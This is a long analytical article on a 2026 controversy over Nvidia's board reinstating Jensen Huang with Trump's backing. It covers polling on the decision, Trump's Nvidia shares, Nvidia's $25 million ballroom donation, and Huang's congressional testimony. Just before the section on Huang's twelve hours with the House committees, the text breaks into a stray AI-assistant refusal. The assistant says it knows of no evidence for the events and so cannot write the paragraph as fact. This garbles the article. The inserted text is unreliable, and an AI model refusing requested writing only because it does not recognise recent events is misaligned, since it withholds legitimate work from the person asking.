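None of this connects the fear of losing work to Huang. Nvidia sells the hardware that AI runs on, so people could make the connection, but they can also worry about AI taking office jobs without having an opinion on who should run a chip company. This part of the Journal's argument is plausible but untested. The main poll on the reinstatement covered national security, the stock market and Huang's conduct, but not whether people minded his return because of what AI might do to their jobs.

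### Data centers, billionaires and the midterms

According to Political Wire's *Nvidia Scandal Hits Trump’s Political Vulnerabilities* (2026), on 14 November, two days after Huang resigned, the Washington Post considered the affair an "explosive political problem" because it combined the issues behind the Democrats' midterm victory. The Post reported that voters had revolted against Trump's handling of the economy and that concerns about AI, data centers, Chinese competition and favors for billionaires were widespread.

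At that point Trump had urged Huang to fight for his job but had not yet pressed the board. The Post was therefore describing trouble that the scandal could cause Trump whatever he did next. If the Post was right, Trump had a strong reason to keep away from Huang, and his decision nine days later looks more reckless. In that case, the scandal would also have done Trump some harm without the reinstatement, and that harm shouldn't be attributed to it.

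Other accounts of the midterms give AI a much smaller part in the result, or none. Stanton (2026), in *How Trump's approval rating changed 4 weeks after midterm loss*, attributes Trump's decline during the year to the cost of living, tariffs and the war with Iran, which pushed up fuel prices. Harry Enten, CNN's data analyst, pointed to tariffs as a key issue. Stevenson likewise blames inflation and Iran for the slump after the election, especially among independents.

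The Post's list is consistent with these accounts if AI was one of several complaints, and if for some voters the complaint about AI was itself about the cost of living. A data center uses a lot of electricity, and people who live near one may blame it when their bills go up. But keeping Huang out of Nvidia would have done nothing for voters angry about the price of petrol, who need different things from a president than voters angry about a data center do.

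Data centers are a more promising issue for Trump's opponents than AI in general, because they are large, visible and close to people's homes. YouGov's *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang’s affair with Alice Huang has compromised* (2026) reports that 61% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans said building new ones was bad for the country, in a survey of 1,628 US citizens on 13 to 16 November. A third of Republicans is a large share for a president to have against him on a project he has promoted since his first week back in office, though most of them presumably have other reasons to vote Republican.

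The suspicion about insiders is better documented than the fear about jobs. YouGov's *Approval of Trump's handling of his job* (2026) reports that 60% of Americans said Trump was using his office for personal gain, and only 26% said he was not. YouGov interviewed them between 9 and 11 November, just after Huang admitted the affair and well before the board took him back. Trump owned Nvidia shares, so the reinstatement gave people who already held this opinion a new example.

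A Verasight poll for the newsletter Strength In Numbers found a similar mood about a week after the election. *Poll* (Morris, 2026) reports broad support for bills to reduce costs and corruption. Respondents also wanted the new Democratic majorities to hold oversight hearings, but were split on impeachment. A candidate could attack the reinstatement to these people by saying Trump fixed it for a rich friend, without having to explain export controls or even mention AI.

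That is useful to Democrats, because they had not agreed on what to say about AI itself. PBS News' *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang* (2026) describes many ambitious Democrats as still looking for the right message. A party that attacks AI too broadly will alienate people who use it every day and people whose savings depend on AI shares. Attacking favoritism toward an AI billionaire avoids that problem. If the Journal's prediction comes true, it will probably be because opponents repeated this charge for two years, and much less because voters made the connection on their own in November.

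### What Americans thought of Huang's return

The best evidence on the reinstatement itself comes from YouGov's survey for The Economist. From 27 to 30 November, YouGov asked 1,633 US citizens eight questions about Huang and Nvidia (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). YouGov's *Congressional Democrats are becoming less unpopular* (2026) reports that 43% thought reinstating him was a bad idea, 19% thought it was a good one and 38% weren't sure.

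Trump did worse than Huang. Only 19% approved of Trump's involvement, while 60% disapproved. So a fair number of people with no firm view on whether Huang should run Nvidia still opposed Trump getting involved in the decision.

That 60% may overstate how much support Trump's role lost him, because exactly 60% in the same survey disapproved of how he was handling his job. The two groups needn't be identical, but the simplest explanation is that most of those who objected to his role already disapproved of him.

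In the survey where 19% approved of what Trump did for Huang, 37% approved of his performance as president. So at least 18% of respondents, or about half of his remaining supporters, approved of his performance but not of what he did for Huang. Some of them disapproved of it and others were unsure, but they had not necessarily changed their minds about Trump.

Republicans were lukewarm too. They called the reinstatement a good idea by 33% to 27%, with about 40% having no opinion, while Democrats called it a bad idea by 64% to 9%. Far more than a third of his party normally supports Trump. Scribner (2026), in *MAGA splinters further over Trump's Nvidia shocker*, describes the backlash as the latest public disagreement between Trump and the "Make America Great Again" movement that he founded. The survey fits a milder version of this, in which ordinary Republicans had not turned against him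 over Nvidia but a large share did not back the decision.

YouGov also compared people who own shares, directly or through a spouse, with people who don't. The rally of 23 November had just made shareholders richer, so their answers help test Trump's economic defense. Yet 45% of shareholders called Huang's return a bad idea, and only 25% called it a good one. If the people who gained most directly from the rally didn't give Trump credit for it, other people are unlikely to give him much.

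The same comparison fits poorly with the Journal's argument. If resentment of AI wealth were the main reason for disliking the reinstatement, people without shares should be more hostile than people with them, but 43% of non-investors called it a bad idea, against 45% of investors. Non-investors were less likely to call it a good idea, at 15%, but more of them answered "not sure" instead. This doesn't refute the Journal, because non-investors may have paid less attention to news about a chip company, but it suggests that something other than being left out of the boom was bothering people.

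China is one possible explanation. In the survey of 13 to 16 November, 54% said that Huang's affair had compromised national security and 17% said it had not. The majority had formed that view without seeing any of the evidence. When the administration vouched for Huang a week later, it was asking these people to trust its word over their own impression.

Peter Baker of the New York Times thinks both explanations are right. In his analysis of 6 December, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Badly Misjudges the Politics of Jensen Huang Case* (2026), he argues that Trump did not realize how hawkish both parties had become toward China or how explosive it would be to give "a billionaire tech lord a free pass." The polls can't separate these two complaints because nobody asked people to choose between them. The distinction matters for how long the damage lasts. Suspicion about a spy could fade if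 investigators clear Huang, but their findings won't change his wealth or the special treatment he received.

A second pollster's result was better for Trump. Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal* found that 32% of likely voters thought the administration was justified in pushing for Huang's return, 48% thought it was not, and 21% weren't sure. Rasmussen questioned 1,121 people on 30 November and 1 December, and the poll had a margin of error of three percentage points.

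The balance against Trump was 16 points in Rasmussen's poll and 41 in YouGov's, only days apart. Rasmussen's results often favor Republicans more than other pollsters' do, and it sampled likely voters rather than all citizens. It also asked about the Trump administration, while YouGov asked about Trump. If anything, the wording of Rasmussen's summary should have hurt him, since it mentions that Huang's lover was accused of spying for China's Communist government. Rasmussen called the voters "divided," but even in its poll, opponents of the intervention outnumbered supporters by three to two.

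### Trump's approval before and after 23 November

Trump did something unpopular, then. If it had cost him support within two weeks, his approval rating should have gone down. It didn't.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Approve | Disapprove | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 22–26 May | 34% | 59% | −26 |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 November | 32% | 63% | −31 |
| Economist/YouGov | 20–23 November | 33% | 63% | −30 |
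| Economist/YouGov | 27–30 November | 37% | 60% | −23 |
| RealClearPolitics average | 5 November | 39.1% | 59.1% | −20 |
| RealClearPolitics average | 1 December | 38.1% | 59.5% | −21.4 |

Net approval is the share who approve minus the share who disapprove. Pollsters calculate it before rounding, so it can differ by a point from the result of subtracting the published figures. The May figures are from YouGov's *Donald Trump drops to record-low for his presidential job approval* (2026), and those for 20 to 23 November are from Political Wire's *Trump Approval at 33%* (2026). The November survey ended on the day Nvidia announced Huang's return, so nearly all the responses came before the announcement.

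After the reinstatement, Trump's popularity rose four points in a week in YouGov's polling. The rise is more likely due to chance than to Americans rewarding him for the reinstatement, given what they told YouGov about his involvement.

Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 randomly chosen people before the reinstatement, and 35% approve of Trump. A week later, 33% of another 1,000 people approve. Each result differs slightly from the whole country's opinion because it depends on which 1,000 people were interviewed. The typical size of that error, called the standard error, is √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points.

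The difference between two polls contains the errors of both. These partly cancel out, so if each poll has a typical error of 1.5 points, the difference has a typical error of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2) rather than 3. Statisticians usually look for a change of about twice that size, or slightly more than four points, before they rule out luck. A newspaper could therefore accurately report that Trump's rating had slipped from 35% to 33% in the polls even if public opinion had not changed.

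Net approval varies even more. When one person in a hundred switches from approving to disapproving, net approval falls by two points, because approval drops by one point and disapproval rises by one. Between two polls of 1,000 people each, a change in net approval of less than about eight points could be due to chance.

YouGov interviews more people, roughly 1,600 per poll, so its thresholds are lower, at a little over three points for approval and between six and seven for net approval. By these thresholds, Trump's late-November gain only just counts as a real change. But pollsters also adjust their raw answers to match the population, which adds error that the simple formula leaves out.

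Trump's ratings in the preceding weeks give another reason for doubt. YouGov says his net approval averaged −26 over its three latest surveys. Two of them were −30 and −23, so the other, from 13 to 16 November, must have been about −25. His net rating went from −31 to about −25, back to −30, and then to −23 in less than three weeks. Most of this movement was probably noise, since it is hard to think of events that would have made him more popular, then less popular, then more popular again.

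Polling averages are steadier. In the RealClearPolitics average, according to Stanton, Trump's net approval fell from −20 on 5 November to −21.7 on about 24 November, then rose to −21.4 by 1 December. Nearly all of the small decline came before the reinstatement could have had any effect. But an average lags behind opinion because it includes polls from the previous week or two. If voters had turned on Trump over Thanksgiving, the 1 December average would have shown only part of the drop.

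Another hopeful sign for Trump comes from the November Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, reported by Stevenson (2026) in *Trump’s approval rating changes direction on 10 key issues in new poll*. His approval had risen since October on 10 of 11 issues, all but the conflict with Iran, although it stayed below 50% on every one. But Rasmussen recorded a new monthly low for him in November. Comparisons of whole months are weak evidence about a decision made in the last week of one of them, and these two point in different directions.

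Even a clear fall would not have shown that Nvidia was responsible, because in those weeks Americans were also paying more for fuel, hearing news of a weak job market and watching both parties adjust to the election. To blame the reinstatement with any confidence, an analyst would want several pollsters to find a drop of more than four points at the same time, soon after 23 November, and ideally the drop would be largest among people who had heard a lot about Huang. There was no sign of such a drop by 6 December.

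This is partly because Trump had so little support left to lose. YouGov already had his approval at 34% in May, then a record low for either of his terms, months before the public knew anything about Alice Huang. The people most likely to be offended by a favor for a billionaire already disapproved of him. Those who still approved in late November had stuck with him through the tariffs, the war and a heavy midterm defeat, so many of them were unlikely to leave over who runs Nvidia.

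Trump might still lose his less committed supporters. YouGov's *Trump's net approval hits a new low* (2026) reports that a quarter of his 2024 voters did not approve of his job performance in the survey that ended on the day of Huang's reinstatement. A week later, 9% of his 2024 voters said they regretted their vote, compared with 1% to 5% between April 2025 and February 2026. But the figure had been between 5% and 10% since September, so the increase began well before he backed Huang's return.

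## Trump's Nvidia shares and the ballroom donation

Trump's investment accounts very probably held millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares when he pressed the company's board to take Huang back. A year earlier, Nvidia had promised $25 million for the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. Most Americans already thought he was using his office for personal gain, and both the shares and the pledge fit that belief.

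Without Trump's Nvidia shares and the ballroom donation, the argument over Huang's reinstatement would be about policy. One side would argue that Nvidia needs him and the other that he is a security risk, and each could look for evidence. Because Trump stands to gain from the decision, opponents can ignore its merits and question his motive, which is harder to defend because nobody can observe it. The rise in Nvidia's shares on 23 November made his economic case look better, but it also increased the amount of money he seemed to have made.

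### What the disclosures reveal about his shares

Presidents must report their assets once a year and their trades within weeks, but NOTUS explains that the law requires only broad ranges, such as $5 million to $25 million for a single holding. Reporters estimate a total by adding up the low ends and the high ends separately, which is why the published figures for Trump's holdings are so far apart.

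A Washington Post review valued Trump's Nvidia shares at $615,000 to $1.3 million at the end of 2024 and $13 million to $62 million at the end of August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Disclosure Review Suggests Trump Held Up to $62 Million in Nvidia Stock* (2026). ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026) puts their value at $12 million or more at the end of 2025. Nvidia's share price rose by only about two-fifths during 2025, so most of that year's increase must have come from buying more shares.

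None of these filings covers November. Trump has up to 45 days to report a trade, so the public may not learn before 7 January 2027 what his accounts bought or sold on the day Huang returned. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock* (2026) states that he "holds tens of millions of dollars worth" of the shares. That may well be true, but the disclosures can't prove he still held that much in late November, and the low end of the Post's range is only $13 million.

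The best evidence that Trump still owned Nvidia shares comes from the White House's defense. White House spokesman Davis Ingle told ABC News that outside institutions manage Trump's portfolio using computer models that copy recognized indexes, such as the Schwab 1000, which covers about a thousand of the largest US companies. Nvidia is among the biggest companies in any such index. If Ingle's description is accurate, the accounts almost certainly held Nvidia shares on 23 November.

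Ingle also said that neither Trump nor his family can influence the investments. The Trump Organization, the family business, said they aren't notified of trades. After CNBC counted 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5 million in Trump's accounts, the company described the arrangement as a way to "avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M*).

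That is a reasonable answer to anyone who suspects Trump of timing his trades. Even 103 trades needn't mean somebody was betting on Nvidia, since a portfolio that copies an index has to adjust its holdings whenever money comes in or goes out. But it doesn't answer the complaint about Huang, because Trump could profit from a rise in Nvidia's share price just by owning the shares, without choosing when to buy them.

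Trump very likely knew that he owned Nvidia shares. Some earlier presidents put their assets in a blind trust, where an independent trustee can sell the original assets without revealing what replaces them. Quartz (2026) reports that Trump's holdings are in a trust overseen by his children, and anyone can read about them in his public filings. The Post's estimate and CNBC's count both came out in the week before he began lobbying the board.

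### How much he gained

A quick estimate of Trump's gain is about $3.8 million, based on the 31.5% rise in Nvidia's shares on 23 November and the disclosed minimum holding of $12 million. This assumes that his accounts had not bought or sold Nvidia shares since New Year, and that the holding was still worth $12 million just before the rally.

The second assumption is wrong. Nvidia ended 2025 at about $187 a share and had fallen to about $124 by Friday 20 November, so a $12 million holding would have shrunk to about $8 million. A 31.5% rise on that is $2.5 million.

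Landers (2026), in *How Trump may have profited from Huang's return to Nvidia*, reported for PBS on 24 November that Trump may have benefited "to the tune of millions of dollars." The lower estimate fits that description. Many news stories used a figure of $15 million, an upper limit that The Intellectualist (2026), in *Trump’s Nvidia Holdings May Have Gained $15 Million*, attributes to the Financial Times. Raw Story's *'Psychotically crooked'* (2026) puts Trump's holding at up to 370,000 shares as of September. Each share gained about $39 on the day, so 370,000 shares would have gained about $14.4 million.

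| Assumed holding | Value on 20 November | Gain on 23 November | Gain left on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million at the end of 2025, no trades since | $8.0 million | $2.5 million | about $1 million |
| 370,000 shares | $46 million | $14.4 million | about $5.5 million |

These are paper gains, and they followed much larger losses. Someone who had owned 370,000 shares since October's record high would have been down about $43 million by 20 November and would still have had a large loss after the rally. The losses don't reduce the conflict of interest, because an official can be as eager to stop a loss as to make a profit.

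It is harder to believe that the money influenced Trump. ABC News notes that Nvidia makes up a small part of his portfolio. His fortune runs to billions of dollars, so a gain of $2.5 million would be well under a tenth of 1% of it. But voters are unlikely to make that comparison, and to most of them $2.5 million in one day is an enormous amount of money.

### The $25 million for the ballroom

Private donors are paying for the ballroom, which is going up on the site of the White House's East Wing. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had given money, but he didn't say how much. A year later, the Washington Post obtained a confidential list showing that Nvidia and Apple had each committed $25 million, according to Reuters' *Nvidia, Apple each gave $25 million for Trump’s ballroom, Washington Post reports* (2026).

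Nvidia gave the money for the ballroom, although some accounts treat Huang as the donor. Raw Story, for instance, calls him a "Trump project donor." According to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), Huang testified on 1 December that the company's board had chosen the amount, and two days later he told senators, "We donated $25 million." He added that the gift was for the "United States ballroom," not for Trump's. A personal gift from Huang might have looked like friendship, but directors are supposed to spend a company's money for the benefit of shareholders, which raises the question of what Nvidia's board expected in return.

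Huang said under oath that Nvidia donated to the ballroom after a person from the White House contacted his team and "presented options of what other people have done." He said the board picked the top option. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after the session that the administration had sought the money before it approved chip sales to China, as The Asian Age's *US Lawmaker* (2026) reports.

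Novaknown adds that Meeks described Trump as the one who asked, which the transcript doesn't support. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang as saying, "I don't know who did, but it wasn't him." NBC News, citing one unnamed person, identified the caller as Meredith O'Rourke, a longtime Trump fundraiser. She works outside the government, but the White House's pledge form for the ballroom listed her as the main contact, so her outside role hardly separates the request from the White House.

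The timing looks bad. On 31 October 2025 Huang said publicly that it was up to Trump whether Nvidia could sell its most advanced chips, the Blackwell line, in China. On 8 December Trump approved sales of the H200, one generation older, in return for 25% of the revenue.

On 7 December 2026, Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote to Huang that records show Nvidia committing $5 million on 7 October 2025 and deciding around 1 November to pay another $20 million, according to The Straits Times' *US senator blasts Nvidia donation for Trump ballroom as ‘pay-to-play scheme’* (2026). If he is right, the timing looks worse, because Nvidia raised its gift from $5 million to $25 million at about the time that Huang was naming Trump as the person who would decide. The increase is also hard to reconcile with Huang's account that the board simply picked the top option, although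 the directors may have considered the question twice.

The H200 approval has other explanations. Trump had met Xi in late October 2025 and agreed to a trade truce, and by 21 November Bloomberg was reporting that the administration was considering the sales. Trump also demanded a large payment for the approval. Huang testified that Trump first asked for half the revenue. If the 25% share applied to all of the $2.4 billion in licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China between August and October 2026, the government was due $600 million from that quarter, or 24 times the donation. Nvidia could still profit greatly on hard terms, because Huang had valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion.

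*Nvidia Sought Secrecy for $25 Million Trump Ballroom Donation, Records Show* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that Nvidia also asked for anonymity, citing fundraising records that the Post obtained. Nvidia wasn't among the 37 donors the White House named in November 2025, even though Huang had already acknowledged the gift. The request is hard to reconcile with Huang's later description of the donation as a proud contribution to a national symbol, though a company may have innocent reasons for keeping such a gift quiet, such as employees who dislike the president.

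Huang denies any connection between the gift and the chip decision. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the Post that the company's support for the country is "independent of any business interests." A spokesperson for Trump and O'Rourke said "He can't be bought" in response to Democrats' questions about his donors.

### What the law forbids a president to do

Federal law bars executive branch employees from taking part in official matters that affect their own finances, so they normally have to sell the asset or stay out of the matter. A cabinet secretary who owned millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and helped arrange government assurances for its board could have committed a crime. Congress exempted the president and vice president from this law, so a president can legally own shares, according to Fortune (2026). However, Richard Painter, George W. Bush's former chief ethics lawyer, told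 the magazine that Trump was in "an unusual position."

A president has no duty to take a view on who runs Nvidia. Trump could have left the question to the board and had another official answer its questions about security. The usual argument for the exemption is therefore weak here. Its premise is that a president can't stay out of decisions that affect companies, because almost all of his do and nobody else can sign a bill or command the armed forces.

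Insider trading laws do cover Trump, as Congress made explicit in 2012. They forbid people to trade on important confidential information in breach of a duty, or to pass it on to someone who will. Trump apparently knew before the market opened on 23 November that Huang was coming back. No evidence has emerged that anyone traded on that knowledge, and holding shares while they rise isn't insider trading.

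Bribery law also applies to Trump, and the Constitution names bribery as a ground for impeachment. A prosecutor would have to show that he sought or accepted something of value in return for being influenced in an official act. The money doesn't have to reach him personally, so a donation to a building project could qualify. Approving chip exports is clearly an official act, but urging a private board to rehire someone may not be. An exchange would be difficult to prove, since suspicious timing and a donor's hope of goodwill are not enough.

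A prosecutor would face two further obstacles. The Justice Department's policy is not to charge a sitting president. In 2024 the Supreme Court also gave presidents broad immunity for official acts and told courts not to examine their motives for those acts. Prosecutors in a bribery case may still use the public record of what a president did, along with evidence of what he demanded or received. While Trump is in office, though, Congress and voters are much more likely to judge him than a jury is.

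### Whether the money influenced him

The donation is on record, and Trump boasts of the intervention. Reporters can document his Nvidia shareholding up to September and reasonably infer that he still held shares after that. But nobody has produced evidence that the shares or the donation caused Trump to do anything.

The donation could not have been payment for Jensen Huang's reinstatement, because Nvidia made it more than a year earlier, before the scandal happened and before the public had heard of Alice Huang. At most it earned goodwill that lasted until he needed it. The suspicion of a direct exchange concerns the H200 approval, which came within weeks of the donation.

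Trump's Nvidia shares are a possible motive for his intervention, but he had stronger ones. He had tied his economic record to AI, he feared a crash, and he had defended Huang from the start. He might well have done the same if he had owned no Nvidia stock.

Trump will find it hard to prove that there was no deal, partly because little of what he and Huang said to each other is in writing. According to Mollman, Huang testified that they spoke a handful of times in the year before the scandal, generally by phone, and that he usually went somewhere private to take the president's calls. Huang also said that he routinely deletes messages and couldn't recall whether he had deleted any from Trump. Investigators may never find proof of a deal for the same reason.

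Trump could have avoided much of this by selling his individual shares when he took office. Critics were already accusing him of self-dealing over his Nvidia stock and the ballroom donation before he helped Huang. The reinstatement let them tie that charge to a particular day, a decision he claims as his own and a dollar figure. If the trading reports due by early January show a large sale of Nvidia stock on 23 November, the White House will have to explain why a portfolio that copies an index sold that day.

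## National security and the break with Republicans in Congress

The complaints about Trump's Nvidia shares and the ballroom came mainly from Democrats. Republicans who repeat them have to suggest that their party's leader is corrupt. The security complaint is much easier for Republicans to make because they don't have to mention Trump. A senator can say that Huang was careless about China and that the board took him back too soon.

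Suspicion of China is also one of the few things the two parties share. In January 2023 the House of Representatives voted 365 to 65 to set up a select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang on 3 December 2026, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, told anyone looking for bipartisanship that "you have found one," according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke next and said she had not met a single American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

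The same complaint may matter to voters who ignore the corruption charge. Trump's remaining supporters had heard for years that he used his office to enrich himself. He had also told many of them for years that China was taking advantage of America. Helping a man whom Chinese intelligence may have targeted conflicts with that message, which is one of the things they like about him. Pollsters had not tested this by early December, but Republican politicians acted as if they believed it.

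### What the administration vouched for

Trump made the security assurance to Nvidia's board sound firm. He told CNBC that "after a lot of research," the administration answered, "No, it's not a problem" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO*, 2026).

Huang later said under oath that Vance had made the offer of reassurance to him by phone, and that he had then told the directors the administration was willing to speak with them, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). The board therefore learned of the offer from Huang himself, but this is less improper than it sounds because the directors still had to hear the answer from officials.

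The bigger problem is that whether Huang was a security risk is a much wider question than whether there was evidence of a crime. Blanche, the attorney general, could vouch for the lack of criminal evidence by checking with his own investigators, but someone can break no law and still be open to blackmail, or leave a laptop where the wrong person can copy it.

Governments usually begin with a counterintelligence debriefing, in which officers ask a possible target what he said, where he went and which devices he had with him, to work out what may have leaked. Huang testified on 1 December, eight days after his reinstatement, that the US government had never debriefed him about Alice Huang. Officials may have learned a good deal from their surveillance of her, but without talking to him, it is hard to see how they could have been confident about what she might have seen or copied.

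Trump's economic argument makes this worse, because if Nvidia can't manage without Huang, he is an unusually valuable target. In the same interview, Ro Khanna asked Huang what he could do to keep a future president from panicking if he left Nvidia. Huang has about 60 people reporting directly to him and no chosen successor. He defended that arrangement, telling Khanna, "I bring something special to the company."

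The board's inquiry, the Justice Department's Megaspeed case and the SEC's reported examination of Nvidia's accounts were all still open when the administration gave its assurance. Huamani and Madhani report that Trump called for Nvidia to continue its internal investigation. The request was sensible but odd, because he had already announced that the research was done.

The board's inquiry was the first to produce a finding. On 4 December, within eleven days of Huang's return, Nvidia told the SEC that its investigation of his actions had identified "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting." A material weakness is a gap in a company's checks serious enough that a large error in its accounts could go undetected. It doesn't prove that the accounts are wrong, and it has no obvious connection to Chinese espionage.

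### What Trump had been told

Trump denied knowing about Huang's affair with Alice Huang. The New York Times called that denial "astonishing" on 23 November, since reports indicated that he "was informed at least twice." The passage, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump’s Extraordinary Nvidia Intervention* (2026), also accuses him of choosing the wealth of investors over the warnings of his own intelligence agencies.

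The reports describe secret briefings, and nobody has published a record of one. It also matters what Trump heard. A claim that Huang was having an affair would be gossip, but a claim that officials suspected the woman of reporting to Beijing would be a warning. A president will forget some of what he hears in briefings, but he is less likely to forget a warning about somebody he talks to. According to Mollman, Huang named Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration.

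The warning about Huang is bad for Trump whether or not officials told him about it. If they did, he kept backing Huang anyway and then denied having been told. If they didn't, they withheld from him a serious warning about one of his closest business allies, and he still vouched for Huang after learning of it from the newspapers.

Axios reported that a highly classified memo warning about the relationship reached Lutnick, the cabinet member whose department decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad. Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, write that this raised questions about how the department had weighed the risk while it was clearing sales to buyers with Chinese ties. The memo is a more promising lead for investigators than Trump's memory, because a memo has a date and a list of recipients.

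### The first Republican objections

John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, wrote on X on the day of the reinstatement: "No national security risk? Based on what?" Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House, wrote that there was "something profoundly wrong" about the reinstatement and that Congress should investigate it.

Neither man's objection is good evidence of a revolt. Cornyn had already been punished for displeasing the president, losing his Senate seat after Trump backed a rival in the Republican primary. Gingrich's objection is more surprising because he is a close Trump ally, but he holds no office. He also blamed "a significant failure in the federal bureaucracy," even though Trump was claiming the decision as his own on television.

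The objections from sitting senators with more to lose are more telling. In *Republicans are finding their voice*, Kight (2026) counts John Curtis of Utah and Cornyn as unsurprising critics, then lists five others who questioned the move on social media: Tom Cotton of Arkansas, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania and Rick Scott of Florida, another close Trump ally. They could easily have kept quiet, because Congress was away for Thanksgiving and no reporter had stopped them in a hallway to ask.

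Some of these senators had less to fear from Trump than they once did. Curtis, Cramer, McCormick and Rick Scott all won six-year terms in 2024, so they won't need his endorsement before 2030, and their terms end two years after his. One unnamed senator told Axios that colleagues who pushed back "understand their future depends on it."

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, warned about the risks of allowing advanced chips into China. He called for "vigorous oversight" and strong, bipartisan export controls. He was less concerned with Huang's return than with the sales to China, which Trump had approved.

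I don't know of any evidence that Jensen Huang left Nvidia and was reinstated with Trump's backing, so I can't write this paragraph as fact. If this happened recently, I may not know about it, and I can write the paragraph from sources you share. If the scenario is fictional, I can write it with an invented executive and company.

### Huang's twelve hours with the House committees

The leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China questioned Huang behind closed doors in a transcribed interview on Tuesday 1 December. The Associated Press had expected three House committees to take part. The interview lasted nearly twelve hours, about twice as long as planned.

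Shortly before it began, CNN asked the White House whether it had sent Huang a letter letting him claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some discussions with advisers confidential. An official replied that the White House "did not direct Jensen to assert executive privilege." The Justice Department said nobody had told him to hold back about his conversations with Trump. The headline of Edwards (2026), *Trump leaves Nvidia CEO twisting in legal jeopardy with sudden rug pull*, presents this as a betrayal, which seems wrong because the privilege belongs to the president, and using it to hide talks with a private businessman would have been legally doubtful and looked terrible.

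However, White House lawyers gave Huang's lawyers guidance before he testified, according to a Politico report relayed in The News International's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang received White House guidance ahead of congressional testimony* (2026). Emails about it came to light after lawmakers asked his lawyers what guidance they had received. The official's answer to CNN may have been accurate, since guidance isn't direction, but it was narrower than it sounded. Huang also said he had talked to Trump after the committee asked him to appear, though not about his testimony.

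Republicans were unimpressed by Huang's answers. That evening, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) listed what he could not recall or did not know. He couldn't say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or on Alice Huang, or why it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. The committees later counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" over twelve hours, or roughly one every three minutes.

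Lawyers tell witnesses not to guess under oath, and the head of a company that size can't remember every customer. But Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of chips and was the reason for the interview, and the committee pointed out that he had 27 days to prepare.

His answers about his own devices were worse for the administration. Huang first said he did not believe Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to them. When pressed, he said he believed he had once fallen asleep in a room with her and the devices, in Shanghai in 2024. The Republican summary goes further, stating that she "had unmonitored access to his devices in China" and that the phone and computer held sensitive Nvidia information. Huang admitted only that she had an opportunity, and there is no public evidence that she took it. Still, a debriefing would have brought out this kind of detail before anyone told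 the board not to worry.

Other parts of the interview help Huang, if lawmakers believe them. He said it had never occurred to him that she was an agent. He also said she had not lobbied him to oppose tighter export controls or to press Trump to allow more advanced chips into China, and had not asked what the president told him. If that is true, a spying operation that ran for more than two years would have achieved little.

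Huang's own statements suggested that he would not have noticed a security problem. He said he was unaware of the FBI's public warnings about Chinese spying, of Chinese intelligence's interest in his technology, or of the Chinese military's use of Nvidia chips. He couldn't recall whether he currently held a security clearance, or whether he had reported his affairs to the government while he had one. The officials who vouched for him could at least have checked his clearance in government records.

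The two Republican chairmen, Brian Mast of Florida and John Moolenaar of Michigan, released the 253-page transcript on Friday 4 December. Mast had accused Huang of "willful blindness." In a gentler joint statement, the chairmen granted that "no one can question Mr. Huang's brilliance," but said he needed to understand the threat of Chinese espionage. Both criticisms were directed at Huang rather than Trump, who had vouched for him.

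### Nvidia's lawyer gives a different account

Huang had repeatedly told the committees that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for complying with export controls and checking customers. The next day, Wednesday 2 December, Teter spent nine hours with the same lawmakers and did not accept that he was responsible.

Gregory Meeks said Teter had described a group of about 52 people instead. *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Meeks's conclusion that "there was no one really in charge in regards to compliance." Nvidia announced its search for a chief compliance officer only after Huang had resigned, which is consistent with Meeks's conclusion. If Meeks is right, the administration had vouched for a chief executive who could not say who at his company was responsible for keeping its chips out of China.

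Mast said Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang. Moolenaar listed discrepancies over security policies, the diversion of chips and the Chinese military's use of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers say Nvidia counsel contradicted Huang after closed-door House interview* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia Lawyer Contradicts Jensen Huang* (2026), reported that both chairmen found Teter forthright and Huang evasive. In his own written statement, however, Moolenaar accused Teter of "alarming cluelessness" about Chinese espionage and of having "passed the buck to subordinates."

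Questioned by Meeks, Teter testified that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a government relations job at Nvidia. Meeks said she had asked while he was in China with Trump. Jensen Huang told Teter about the request, and Meeks thought Teter had advised against it. Meeks found it "incredible" that Jensen Huang hadn't mentioned this the day before. The omission isn't a contradiction, but the request matters because the job would have brought her close to the officials who write the export rules. Either a spy or an ambitious fixer would want that access, so the request doesn't settle whether she was a spy.

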